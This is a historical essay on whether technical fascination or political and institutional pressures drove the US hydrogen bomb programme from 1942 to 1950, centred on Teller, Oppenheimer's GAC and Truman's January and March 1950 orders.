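# Do scientists make dangerous research choices out of technical fascination or because of institutional incentives?

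## The question, the terms and the hydrogen bomb in outline

Scientists have often worked on technologies that they themselves thought dangerous, and historians disagree about why. Much of the disagreement starts from a remark by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory when it built the first atomic bombs. In April 1954, at a closed hearing on whether he could keep his security clearance, he said: "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it." He added that the argument about how to use it comes only after the technical success. The Cornell University Press edition of the transcript dates this remark to 13 April. Three days later he said that by 1951 the American hydrogen bomb programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that".

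Oppenheimer thought physicists built the hydrogen bomb because they had found an elegant design that would work, and that they put off the question of whether to build it. Many historians say instead that physicists followed orders and funding after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb and President Harry Truman decided to respond. People now have much the same argument about whether artificial intelligence (AI) researchers are driven by curiosity or by pay, prestige and competition.

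Both explanations can be partly true. The useful question is which had more influence, on which scientists, and when. Answering it requires some care in defining the terms.

### What the terms mean

Technical fascination is attraction to a problem because it is interesting, elegant or difficult, apart from any reward for solving it. Oppenheimer's narrower phrase, "technically sweet", describes a design so elegant and workable that scientists feel drawn to carry it out. A problem can therefore fascinate scientists for years before anyone finds a technically sweet solution, as the hydrogen bomb did from 1942 until 1951.

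Fascination also differs from a sense of duty to find things out, since a physicist could feel that duty and still find the problem dull. Galison and Bernstein (1989) discuss this duty as the "scientific imperative" in *In Any Light*, a history of the scientists' quarrel over the hydrogen bomb.

Institutional incentives are rewards and pressures from outside the technical problem: pay, funding, status, orders, and competition between states, laboratories or companies. The category is so wide, covering both a consultant's fee and the Soviet bomb, that anyone defending an institutional explanation can nearly always find some incentive. Such an explanation is not very useful unless it names the incentive and the person it affected. Fear of a rival state counts as an institutional incentive, even where a scientist felt it as patriotism. A purely moral objection to a weapon, which some of the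 physicists in this history had, is neither an institutional incentive nor technical fascination.

A rationalization is a reason that someone gives for a choice but that did not produce it. The person may give it sincerely, since people can be wrong about their own motives. The reason may even be true. A physicist may correctly call a design elegant and still have joined the project for the sake of his career. Another may have joined because he loved the problem, and afterwards talk about the Soviet threat. So what scientists later said about their motives is evidence, but it cannot settle the question alone.

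### Four choices

At least four kinds of choice went into "the decision to build the hydrogen bomb", though people speak of it as if somebody had made it on a particular day.

Proposing a project means suggesting that an idea be pursued. Over lunch early in 1942, Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who ran the first nuclear reactor later that year, and Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born theorist, discussed a hydrogen bomb as a possible part of the war effort. Authorising a project means committing an institution's money, people and authority to it, as President Truman did for the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950.

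Joining is an individual's choice to take part, and the clearest early example is Hans Bethe's refusal. In October 1949 Teller travelled to Ithaca, New York, to recruit Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. Bethe then had a long talk with the physicist Victor Weisskopf about what a war with hydrogen bombs would be like. According to Galison and Bernstein, they agreed that even after a victory the world would not be the one they wanted to preserve, and Bethe declined to join.

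Continuing means carrying on with research when there is a chance to stop. In September 1945, with the war over, Oppenheimer and three other senior scientists advised Washington against developing the hydrogen bomb. Norris Bradbury, the new director of Los Alamos, still kept a small group working on it.

The best explanation may differ from one of these choices to the next, because the people making them had such different roles. Truman was not working on the physics, so if technical fascination affected his order at all, it did so through the scientists who lobbied him and the officials around him. Bethe could not authorise a bomb programme and could decide only whether to work on one. The same person could also choose differently at different times. Fermi discussed the idea with Teller in 1942, opposed it in September 1945, urged the government to pursue it in 1947, and signed a statement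 against it in October 1949. His interest in the physics can hardly have changed each time his position did, though it may have mattered more at some of those moments than at others.

### What "explains better" means

The counterfactual test is a way to compare explanations for a single choice by imagining one factor removed, with the rest unchanged, and asking whether the person would have chosen differently. One factor explains the choice better than another if removing it would have been more likely to change the choice.

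Suppose a physicist joins a weapons laboratory that offers her a hard problem and a good salary. If she would have refused dull work at the same salary but taken the hard problem for very little money, fascination explains her choice. If she would have refused in both cases, only the problem and the salary together explain it.

Sometimes either the problem or the money alone would have been enough to make a scientist come. Applying the test to one factor at a time then makes it look as if neither mattered, although she would not have come if both had been missing. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it is a real risk with scientists, who tend to be well paid for doing what they like. It helps to ask when she would have come and for how long, as well as whether she would have come at all. Without the money she might have come two years later, or for a summer instead of full time,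 and that difference is still an effect of the money.

Nobody can rerun 1950 without the Soviet bomb. The nearest substitute is a moment when one factor changed sharply while the others stayed roughly the same. Finding such moments requires exact dates.

### The weapon and the people in charge of it

An atomic bomb releases energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium or plutonium. A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, adds fusion, the joining of light nuclei such as those of hydrogen, and needs an atomic bomb to set it off. Its explosive power has no natural upper limit because a designer can keep adding fuel.

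From 1947 a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), ran American nuclear weapons work. It had five commissioners, chaired by David Lilienthal until early 1950. The General Advisory Committee (GAC), a panel of nine outside experts chaired by Oppenheimer until 1952, advised the AEC "on scientific and technical matters", as quoted in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Making the H-Bomb* (2009). Most members were eminent academic scientists, but they also included the director of Bell Laboratories and an engineer from the United Fruit company. The GAC could make recommendations but could not start or stop a programme, and the President decided whether to commit to a new class of weapon.

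Physicists pursued an early hydrogen bomb design, called the Super, from 1942 to 1950, but calculations eventually showed that it would probably not work. In 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam worked out a new design at Los Alamos that made a hydrogen bomb practical. Oppenheimer called this second design, known as the Teller–Ulam design, "sweet".

### Chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
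| Summer 1942 | Oppenheimer hosts a meeting of theorists at Berkeley, who conclude that a hydrogen bomb looks possible |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| 28–30 October 1949 | The GAC meets and advises against an all-out effort to build the Super |
| 31 January 1950 | Truman orders the AEC to continue work on the hydrogen bomb |
| 10 March 1950 | Truman gives that work the highest priority |
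| 25 June 1950 | The Korean War begins |
| 9 March 1951 | Teller and Ulam set out their new design in a Los Alamos report |
| June 1951 | AEC commissioners, GAC members and weapons physicists meet at Princeton and back the new design |
| 1 November 1952 | The United States explodes its first full-scale hydrogen device, in the Pacific |
| April–May 1954 | An AEC board hears the case against Oppenheimer |

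Very little happened in the first seven years. Los Alamos gave the Super a low priority during the war, partly because the atomic bomb came first and partly because, by February 1944, the theorists feared that the fuel would lose heat too fast to ignite. The only solution they could see required tritium, a form of hydrogen that was extremely hard to produce. A conference at Los Alamos in April 1946 still concluded, in a report that Teller helped write, that a superbomb could probably be built. The AEC decided in February 1947 to take the next steps.

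Those steps were small. By Teller's own later count, which Galison and Bernstein cite, senior physicists spent roughly eleven months working on the Super between 1947 and 1949: Robert Richtmyer eight, Lothar Nordheim one, and Teller himself about two. Two or three helpers also did calculations for a year. In August 1949, when Teller listed subjects for a coming meeting on weapons, he put the hydrogen bomb last.

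The Soviet atomic test made the decision about the Super more urgent. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* dates the test to 29 August 1949. According to the Air & Space Forces Association, an American aircraft collected radioactive air east of Kamchatka on 3 September, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five AEC commissioners, proposed an intensive effort on the Super, comparable if necessary to the one that had produced the atomic bomb. The AEC referred the question to the GAC, and eight of the GAC's nine members met at the end of the month.

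None of the eight would endorse a high-priority programme. The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. A majority of six, including Oppenheimer, estimated that such a bomb would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing atomic bombs and damage 20 to 100 times the area. They wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other nations, including the Soviet Union, to join in a pledge not to develop it. On 9 November the AEC commissioners split three to two against the weapon.

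Truman overrode that advice, with the Soviet test much on his mind. His order of January 1950 was more limited than people often suppose. In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he publicly directed the AEC to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. His letter to Lilienthal that day, as summarised in NonProArchive's *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), more specifically directed the AEC to assess whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible. The letter left the AEC and the Department of Defense to set the scale and pace of the work together, as Foster, the Acting Secretary of Defense, later reminded his colleagues in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*. So in January Truman authorised work to find out whether the bomb could be made,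 but did not yet order its manufacture. The work received higher priority in March, after a second report from the committee of senior officials that had advised him in January.

Truman's order did not help with the physics. *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history, places the "declining prospects for the Super" between February and June 1950, just after he gave it (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972). When the Korean War broke out that June, the hydrogen bomb was a top priority, but no one could show that any design would work. Teller and Ulam's report came in March 1951, and the first test, about twenty months later, released energy equivalent to 10.4 million tons of TNT.

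The Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts* records that the AEC suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953 and revoked it in June 1954, and that the US government vacated that decision in 2022. Oppenheimer called the design sweet at the hearing, nearly three years after the Princeton meeting and more than four years after Truman's order. The Teller–Ulam report came a little over thirteen months after that order. The design did not yet exist when the GAC advised against going ahead, or when Truman told the AEC to do so.

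## The case that technical interest drives dangerous research

Physicists kept the hydrogen bomb under discussion for seven years before Truman's order, without a workable design and with little encouragement from the armed forces. People who think technical interest drives dangerous research start from facts like this one. They argue that a general or a president can choose only among weapons that someone has told him are possible, and that the people who can tell him work in laboratories, often because they find the problems absorbing. In their view, scientists therefore think of new weapons first and keep working on them through difficulties that would make a less interested person stop.

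Technical interest explains why scientists propose and continue dangerous projects much better than it explains why those projects are authorised. The hydrogen bomb is the best example of technical interest driving such research, mainly because of Edward Teller.

### The physicists' idea

When Teller and Fermi first talked about a hydrogen bomb in 1942, physicists expected the atomic bomb to be easy to build. Bethe recalled in 1954 that they had thought a fission bomb would be very simple to assemble, so they could put their main effort into thermonuclear weapons. Galison and Bernstein conclude that the atomic bomb looked like a task that might challenge industry but not scientists, while the fusion problem looked harder and more interesting. They think this helps explain why Oppenheimer, Fermi, Bethe and the theorist Robert Serber all strongly endorsed a weapon that they later opposed.

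The fusion bomb also had military attractions in the middle of a world war. Its fuel would cost cents per gram, compared with hundreds of dollars for fissionable material, and its explosion had no upper limit. Bethe's recollection is evidence of which problem the physicists expected to spend their time on, but not of whether they would have felt the same about an equally interesting problem that led to a weaker weapon.

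The physics still appealed to scientists after the war. According to Galison and Bernstein, many physicists were fascinated by the idea of producing on earth a reaction that had occurred only in stars. In October 1945 Norris Bradbury told a council of his staff at Los Alamos that they had to know how terrible nuclear energy could be, much as doctors study cancer without wanting anyone to catch it. He added that further tests would give people at the laboratory "some intellectual stimulus", and that another explosion like Trinity, the first atomic test, "might even be FUN" if it had no direct connection with weapons.

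Bradbury said this to colleagues at the time, so it is better evidence than most later recollections. His laboratory was losing staff, which gave him a practical reason to make the work sound attractive. But he would have had no reason to mention fun to people who found the tests dull.

The armed forces showed much less interest. By the summer of 1948 they had still not said they wanted a hydrogen bomb. When military representatives met the GAC in October 1949, they apparently had no agreed view of what it would be for, and General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought its chief value was "psychological". Industry had little at stake, and Los Alamos had less influence in Washington than the GAC. Galison and Bernstein conclude that scientists, rather than a military-industrial complex (the armed forces and the companies that supply them), first pushed for the weapon.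 Some of these scientists kept the idea alive during the war and brought it to political leaders afterwards.

This is strong evidence about who proposed the hydrogen bomb but weaker evidence about why, because a scientist can propose a weapon out of fear or ambition as easily as out of interest in the physics.

### Teller before the Soviet test

Teller's wartime work is the clearest sign of technical fascination. From the autumn of 1943 he directed the theoretical work at Los Alamos on the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, but the laboratory soon treated it as a low priority. Bethe, formally his superior, very much wanted his help with the atomic bomb. Teller had already contributed crucially to implosion, the technique of squeezing plutonium to set off the explosion. But he insisted on working on the Super, and with Bethe's and Oppenheimer's approval he spent nearly all of the last year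 of the war on it while most of his colleagues worked on fission weapons.

Teller's wartime work on the hydrogen bomb is hard to explain by outside incentives. The war effort, the laboratory's priorities and his superior's wishes all favoured the atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union was still an ally. Teller may have liked having a project of his own. He was also optimistic about it. In October 1944 he told Washington that about 100 scientists and technicians could do the job, and that a hydrogen bomb would probably become feasible fairly soon after the first atomic bomb. Still, if the problem had bored him, he would surely have worked on the atomic bomb instead.

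After Hiroshima, the senior physicists who advised Washington turned against the hydrogen bomb, but Teller did not. He wrote to Fermi on 31 October 1945 that if the weapon was possible, nobody had the power to prevent it. But his commitment had limits. When Los Alamos would not mount the vigorous fusion programme he wanted, he returned to academic physics at the University of Chicago, hoping that the laboratory would continue working on the hydrogen bomb.

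In the spring of 1946 Teller and the mathematician John von Neumann were eager for a conference at Los Alamos that would endorse a sizeable hydrogen bomb programme. Philip Morrison, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, feared that the country might slide into building the weapon through purely scientific decisions, with no ruling from the President. He urged Serber, Oppenheimer and Bethe to attend so that somebody would argue with "the enthusiasts", whose work he called "ingenious but uncritical". Serber went, but Oppenheimer, Bethe and Fermi did not. Teller then helped to write a report predicting that simple modifications would fix any part of the design that proved faulty.

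Morrison had noticed that technical interest can influence a decision even when nobody is lobbying. The people who like a problem go to the meetings about it and write the reports, so officials learn whether a weapon is feasible from the people who most want the answer to be yes. Fermi seems to have had a similar worry. In March 1947 he told the GAC that the work needed a theorist of Teller's ability "but with a high degree of pessimism" about thermonuclear devices. Bethe later said, in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, that new calculations had shown the technical optimism of autumn 1949 to have a very shaky basis. Enthusiasm may therefore have helped the project by making it look easier than it was, though the GAC members who gave it a better than even chance in 1949 were not enthusiasts.

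### The calculations of 1950

Truman's order led to the large programme that Teller had wanted, but within months new calculations cast doubt on his design. Stanislaw Ulam, working with very little help and apart from the main theoretical effort, calculated that the Super would need far more tritium than Teller had estimated. That summer Fermi and Ulam found that a fusion reaction in pure deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen intended as the main fuel, would probably die out. Ulam recalled that the bad news once brought Teller to tears of frustration. When Teller defended the project before the GAC that autumn, he "could offer little more than determination", according to the AEC's official history, as quoted by Galison and Bernstein.

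In *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program*, Bethe (1952) judged that every important point of the 1946 programme had turned out to be wrong. He wrote that almost any scientist other than Teller would have abandoned the work after the 1950 results. He credited the new design of 1951 solely to Teller's "persistent belief" that thermonuclear reactions were practical. Bethe had refused to join the project in 1949 and had criticised it in public, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate Teller's contribution.

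But he wrote the memorandum partly to answer the charge that Los Alamos had worked too slowly since Truman's order. If the breakthrough was a matter of inspiration, more money and staff would not have brought it sooner. Teller, who had complained about the pace, argued that the design had grown naturally out of earlier work, which implied that more effort would have produced it years before. Galison and Bernstein point out the irony that Teller's opponents stressed his genius while Teller played it down. Each man's account supported his side in the dispute over delay, so neither is a neutral report of how much Teller mattered.

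The memorandum also describes a good deal of luck. Los Alamos had planned a fusion experiment in the Pacific for the spring of 1951 and kept to the plan even though the Super seemed to have failed. Largely by accident, it chose a mechanism in which radiation from a fission bomb would compress the fusion fuel as well as heat it. That choice led theorists to think about fusion at high densities, and after several months Teller made what Bethe called a "bold extrapolation" from it. Meanwhile, in December 1950, Ulam had suggested using the energy of a fission bomb for compression. He was trying to use fissionable material more efficiently and was not thinking about hydrogen bombs. The Teller–Ulam design combined these ideas.

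Teller needed a laboratory as well as persistence. He had been interested in the hydrogen bomb since 1942, but the practical design came only after Truman's order put Los Alamos to work on it at full scale. Bethe thought it remarkable that the idea had come so soon after that work resumed. If Bethe was right about the other scientists, the project would probably have died in 1950 without Teller. But without the programme, Teller would have had no Pacific experiment to start people thinking about compression. The absence of either would probably have changed what happened, at least for some years.

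### Zuckerman and York on the arms race

Solly Zuckerman, chief scientific adviser to the British Ministry of Defence from 1960 to 1966 and to the British government from 1964 to 1971, made the argument far more general. Around 1980, he was arguing that laboratory scientists, not soldiers, begin each step of the nuclear arms race. Without the scientists' work, he reasoned, military and political leaders would have no basis for moving forward (GBH, *Interview with Solly Zuckerman, 1987*).

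In *Britain and the bomb*, Zuckerman (1981) argued that military experience contributes almost nothing to complex nuclear systems. He wrote that no military genius had gone into designing intercontinental missiles, and that the firms that made them might just as well operate them. If politicians wanted peace, he argued, they would "have to take charge of the technical men".

One of Zuckerman's examples again involves Teller. Researchers at the Livermore laboratory in California, a second weapons laboratory that Teller had lobbied for, were working on lasers powered by nuclear explosions. As Zuckerman understood it, this work prompted Teller to approach President Ronald Reagan, which led to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme for defending the United States against missiles. The story fits the thesis well, but Zuckerman was a British observer of an American decision.

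The American physicist Herbert York, the first director of Livermore, had reached a similar view earlier. In *Race to Oblivion* (1970), he wrote as a participant in the arms race and blamed it partly on technologists' enthusiasm. He gives a more mixed picture in his history, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. He calls Teller the weapon's leading advocate for years, but also says that the theoretical work never had a very high priority and had produced no practical result by 1949. He dates the concerted campaign for the bomb to the weeks after the Soviet test and names eight people in it. Four were scientists at Los Alamos or Berkeley, and the others were an AEC commissioner, a senator, the senator's chief of staff and a Department of Defense official.

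Zuckerman and York had inside knowledge of weapons work, so their agreement should carry some weight. But a government adviser mostly sees the proposals that laboratories send up, and he probably remembers the ones that succeeded, so he could easily overestimate how often a laboratory's idea becomes a weapon. Their thesis is also more about who acts first than about why. A designer might propose a new warhead because he finds it fascinating, or because his laboratory will need work next year.

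Zuckerman did not think scientists acted alone. He described American senators as under pressure from military chiefs, industry and their constituents. He also recalled that in 1960 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, declared support for a ban on all nuclear tests without needing the agreement of the heads of the weapons laboratories. A British politician who wanted to take charge of the scientists could apparently do so, at least in public statements.

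Britain's next decision about testing fits the general thesis poorly. In 1961, after the Soviet Union broke a three-year international moratorium on nuclear tests, Britain agreed to resume testing in partnership with the United States. In *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, Moore used archival records and found great reluctance to resume and no strong lobbying for tests by atomic scientists or the military. Ministers' real reason was to support the United States, though they found it convenient to call the tests a technical necessity. Meanwhile, some of Britain's atomic scientists were working hard on ways to detect tests, which a ban would require. Zuckerman was the defence ministry's chief scientific adviser throughout.

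He had better evidence from the two larger powers. *For British eyes only*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports his recollection that American and Soviet weapons experts had used the moratorium to plan the largest programme of tests their countries had ever carried out, which the British had not realised at the time. The experts may have done this out of enthusiasm, or as a precaution in case the other side started testing again. The tests still had to wait until the governments decided to resume.

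### Teller's motives and the limits of persistence

Even Teller, the best example of fascination, had political reasons for wanting the hydrogen bomb. By the winter of 1945–46 he greatly distrusted the Soviet Union and thought better nuclear weapons were essential to American security. In a letter to colleagues at Los Alamos on 13 October 1949, he warned that if the Russians demonstrated a hydrogen bomb first, "our situation will be hopeless". He also believed scientists had a duty to explore what nature made possible, which is a separate motive from fascination.

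The dates separate these motives in some years but not in others. Fear of the Soviet Union is a poor explanation for Teller's choice to work on the Super in 1944, when the atomic bomb was much closer to being ready, but a good one in October 1949. Seven weeks before his letter, he had put the hydrogen bomb last on a list of subjects for a meeting, and Galison and Bernstein think that even he had given up hope of a vigorous programme by then. In those seven weeks he learned of the Soviet test, while the physics became no more interesting. By late 1950 his interest, his fear of the Soviets and presumably his pride all gave him reasons to continue. Bethe's phrase "persistent belief" fits any of these motives, and it is probably impossible to say now which of them were necessary for him to continue.

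Ernest Lawrence, the director of the Berkeley Radiation Laboratory, had paid little if any attention to the hydrogen bomb before October 1949. Within days of taking it up, he and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez were campaigning for it in Washington. His campaign can be explained by the Soviet atomic test but not by a long attachment to the problem.

Interest in the physics did not always help the bomb. Ulam said he never felt it was immoral "to try to calculate physical phenomena", and his calculations did more than anyone's to show that the Super would fail. Fermi had signed a statement against the weapon in 1949 but still went to Los Alamos to work on the problem with Ulam. Curiosity made both men want to know whether the design would work, and for several months it seemed that it would not. Teller wanted it to work, which is a stronger commitment than curiosity and riskier in a government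 adviser.

Edward Teller's years of advocacy kept the hydrogen bomb open as an option. When officials looked for a response to the Soviet atomic bomb in the autumn of 1949, they had a rough design and a well-known physicist who would vouch for it. But the idea would probably have been available without him. Oppenheimer had urged in 1944 that work on thermonuclear reactions go ahead promptly after the war, and Fermi had helped to revive the project in 1947. Soviet physicists exploded their own first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, though by then the American tests had shown that such a bomb could be built.

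Scientists can also keep an option open without persuading a government to choose it. Between 1945 and 1949, Teller's advocacy secured only a small programme for the hydrogen bomb. Bethe traced Truman's order to a joint recommendation by Teller and Los Alamos, made in response to the Soviet test. Galison and Bernstein agree that physicists brought the weapon to policymakers' attention, but they think Truman and his Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, decided for their own reasons and were not swayed by lobbying from scientists on either side.

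## The case that politics decided Truman's order of January 1950

In January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would work on the hydrogen bomb. The physics had hardly changed since the previous summer, when the programme was still very small. Most of the government's scientific advisers on nuclear weapons opposed the project, but Truman authorised it, mainly because he thought the Soviet Union could build the bomb too. His order is therefore very hard to explain by technical fascination.

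But some scientists did lobby hard for the bomb. How much their lobbying mattered depends on who first raised the subject, what they said about it, and when Truman decided.

### From the Soviet test to the lobbying

Physicists had often predicted that the Soviet Union could build an atomic bomb about five years after Hiroshima. It took four, and the news still shocked politicians and the armed forces. Galison and Bernstein quote James Webb, the Under Secretary of State, telling the Cabinet on 23 September that the country was now "in a straight race with the Russians".

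Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw the AEC and often wanted larger weapons programmes than Truman would pay for. When it met on 29 September, within a week of Truman's announcement of the Soviet atomic test, it had a list of 23 possible ways to improve American nuclear weapons, including an all-out effort on the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. In the same week the GAC decided to recommend nothing new. Oppenheimer explained that its members thought the public and political reaction would matter more than the test itself, and that they could not predict that reaction.

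Lewis Strauss took his memorandum of 5 October to Senator Brien McMahon, the Democrat who chaired the Joint Committee, and to Sidney Souers, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, which coordinated foreign and military policy for the President. Souers recalled many years later that he had asked Truman whether he knew anything about a hydrogen bomb. *Norris Bradbury and Edward Teller* (Meade, 2018) gives Truman's reply as "No, but you tell Strauss to go to it and fast." Souers may not have remembered the exact words, but if he had the gist right, Truman favoured going ahead when he knew almost nothing about the weapon, so its technical appeal can hardly have been his reason.

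Ernest Lawrence, Luis Alvarez and the chemist Wendell Latimer, all at Berkeley, took up the Super independently of Strauss. On 7 October Lawrence and Alvarez went to Los Alamos, where Teller and three colleagues said the project had a good chance if plenty of tritium was available. Three days later they had lunch with McMahon and, according to a memorandum in his committee's files, told him that the Soviet Union was giving the hydrogen bomb top priority. They pointed out that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza was a leading authority on light elements, and that a country unable to match the Americans in ordinary atomic bombs had every incentive to get the larger weapon first. They added that for the first time they feared the United States might lose a war.

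They based their belief that the Soviet Union was ahead on guesses about what it would want to do. A week later McMahon cited the same fear to the AEC as a reason for a programme as urgent as the one that had built the atomic bomb.

David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, complained in his diary that Lawrence and Alvarez were "drooling over" the Super. He disliked the weapon and the campaign for it, so his description may be unfair, but he clearly saw enthusiasm as well as fear. But Lawrence and Alvarez talked to McMahon about the Soviet Union. Even if the physics excited them, they seem to have understood that a senator would care much more about losing a war.

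### What the scientific advisers said

The AEC asked the GAC some practical questions. Would the United States use a Super if it had one? Would one be worth two, five or fifty existing bombs? What would it require in money, facilities and scientific talent?

The eight members of the General Advisory Committee who met at the end of October all advised against a crash programme to build the Super, partly on technical grounds. They explained that only a full test could show whether a given design worked, and that it might take many tests to produce a workable model or establish that none was possible. They also could not tell whether the Super would be cheaper than fission bombs per square mile destroyed.

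Oppenheimer had criticized the design more harshly a week earlier, in a letter to James Conant, the president of Harvard and a fellow member of the GAC. He wrote that he was not sure "the miserable thing" would work, or that anything but an ox cart could carry it to a target. He also wrote that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon. Nine days later he signed the majority's call to renounce it. He later attributed much of this change to Conant, who firmly opposed the bomb on moral grounds. Lilienthal also thought that without Conant the committee might well have supported the Super.

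The committee recommended responding to the Soviet test with more work on battlefield atomic weapons and high-priority studies of how to produce more fissionable material. It also supported the "booster", a fission bomb that uses a small amount of fusion fuel to increase its power. Truman could have answered the Soviet test with more and better atomic bombs, and his own scientific advisers would have supported him.

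McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the GAC's advice on scientific and technical matters had almost always been decisive. This time the commissioners split, and the Atomic Energy Commission (1949) told Truman, in a memorandum printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that scientists were divided. It reported that several had become "missionaries for the project" while others equally distinguished opposed it, and that members of Congress were pressing for early action. A president who read this could find eminent scientists on either side, so he had to decide on some other basis.

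### How Truman decided

On 19 November Truman appointed three men to advise him: Lilienthal, who opposed the bomb; Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, who wanted it; and Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, who had the deciding vote. They met only twice. The first meeting, on 22 December, went so badly that Acheson decided to negotiate with the other two separately.

Meanwhile, supporters of the bomb were writing to the President. In a 5,000-word letter on 21 November, McMahon asked what moral difference there could be between one Super that scorched 1,000 square miles and 143 fission bombs that destroyed the same area. Strauss argued in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* of 25 November that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds.

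The heads of the armed services had the most influence. In a memorandum to Johnson dated 23 November, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have a hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. They wanted the government to determine whether such a bomb was feasible, and they did not think American restraint would stop anyone else from building one. They also expected the bomb to deter war and to use uranium ore more efficiently than fission bombs. On 13 January they sent a longer paper, which estimated that developing a single weapon to test feasibility would cost $100–200 million. Johnson gave this paper directly to Truman, and by 19 January Truman had told Acheson that it made sense to him.

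Acheson heard the other side from Oppenheimer and Conant, but afterwards told an associate that he could not see how anyone would persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm "by example". According to Meade, he thought the Soviet Union would go ahead whatever the United States did, and that the American people would not tolerate a delay in such important research. Galison and Bernstein add that he believed military power helped diplomacy. Critics already blamed him for "losing" China to the Communists, and he may not have wanted them to blame him for American weakness as well.

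Truman was also running out of time to decide in private. In November the *Washington Post* reported on the secret debate, and Truman then barred government employees and scientific advisers from discussing it publicly. In January newspaper columnists published more about it. McMahon warned Truman that at least one Democrat on the Joint Committee would speak out on the floor of Congress unless Truman approved the project. By the end of the month the AEC's majority against the bomb was weakening. Commissioner Henry Smyth hinted that he might now support it, and Commissioner Sumner Pike said he did not know what his own views were.

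The three advisers met for the second time on 31 January. Acheson brought a draft with four recommendations. One would have let Truman put off deciding whether to produce more hydrogen bombs than a test required. Johnson objected to any restriction on production, so Acheson removed that recommendation. Lilienthal signed the rest but asked to explain his doubts to the President in person.

When the three saw Truman shortly after 12:30, he soon cut Lilienthal short. Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard about the meeting from Acheson, reported that Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?", that they all nodded, and that Truman said that in that case there was no choice. The meeting lasted seven minutes, and Truman did not read the supporting analysis. General Bradley of the Joint Chiefs, who had met privately with Truman three times that month to discuss the bomb, wrote in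 his memoirs that Truman had already made up his mind.

The question in that meeting was whether the Soviets could build the bomb, and the GAC had in effect already answered it. If American scientists had a better than even chance of building the weapon within five years, Soviet scientists could probably build it eventually. Truman therefore did not need enthusiasts to supply the technical judgement that mattered most to him, because the bomb's opponents had given him one that was good enough.

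### The Fuchs case and the order of 10 March

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946 and passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. He confessed in Britain four days before Truman's January order. Historians disagree about whether Truman knew when he gave the order. Coffey, in *Building the hydrogen bomb*, writes that Truman had heard the news a few days earlier. York claimed that Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal knew by 31 January. Galison and Bernstein found no evidence from the time for York's claim and a good deal against it, and they say Truman learned of the confession on 1 February, the day after the order. Bundy also thought the confession had come too late to influence Truman. Galison and Bernstein's date is the best documented, so the Fuchs case probably had no effect on the January order.

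The Fuchs case had much more effect on what Truman did next. Fuchs had attended the conference on the Super in April 1946, and some newspapers announced that he had given away the secret of the hydrogen bomb. Millard Tydings, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said that Fuchs might have saved the Soviet programme a year or more. McMahon, Strauss and Johnson all assumed the worst.

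Oppenheimer doubted that Fuchs had known anything useful about the hydrogen bomb. On 27 February he told defence and State Department officials that if the Soviets had made progress with what Fuchs gave them, "they were marvelous indeed". Bethe later judged that every important point of the 1946 programme was wrong, which suggests that Oppenheimer had a good case. But officials were unwilling to risk his being mistaken.

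On 10 March Truman secretly approved preparations to produce the hydrogen bomb, before scientists knew whether they could make one. Galison and Bernstein say this "virtually committed" the United States to mass production if the weapon proved possible. They think the Fuchs case and a gloomy new military assessment of what atomic bombing could achieve helped push Truman to this decision.

The March order is even harder to explain by technical fascination than the January one. Later that month Norris Bradbury complained to an AEC official that Oppenheimer, Bethe, Weisskopf and the people they influenced lacked enthusiasm for the programme. Truman was planning to manufacture a weapon before its designers knew how to build it. Only the fear of what Fuchs had revealed and the military's view of its own plans had changed since January.

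### Which kind of politics

Most historians of the decision agree that scientists' interest in the bomb was not why Truman approved it. They disagree about which outside pressures mattered and how much he had really decided.

Galison and Bernstein think scientists did not sway Truman or Acheson. They argue that by late January the decision was almost inevitable, given Truman's own inclinations, his worry about Congress and public opinion, and his respect for Acheson. This fits the sequence of events well. Acheson heard Oppenheimer's arguments and rejected them, and Truman had shown his support for the bomb before the committee finished its work. But Truman and Acheson may have been less independent of scientists than Galison and Bernstein suggest. McMahon, one of the people pressing Truman hardest, had earlier given the AEC warnings that repeated what Lawrence and Alvarez told him at lunch.

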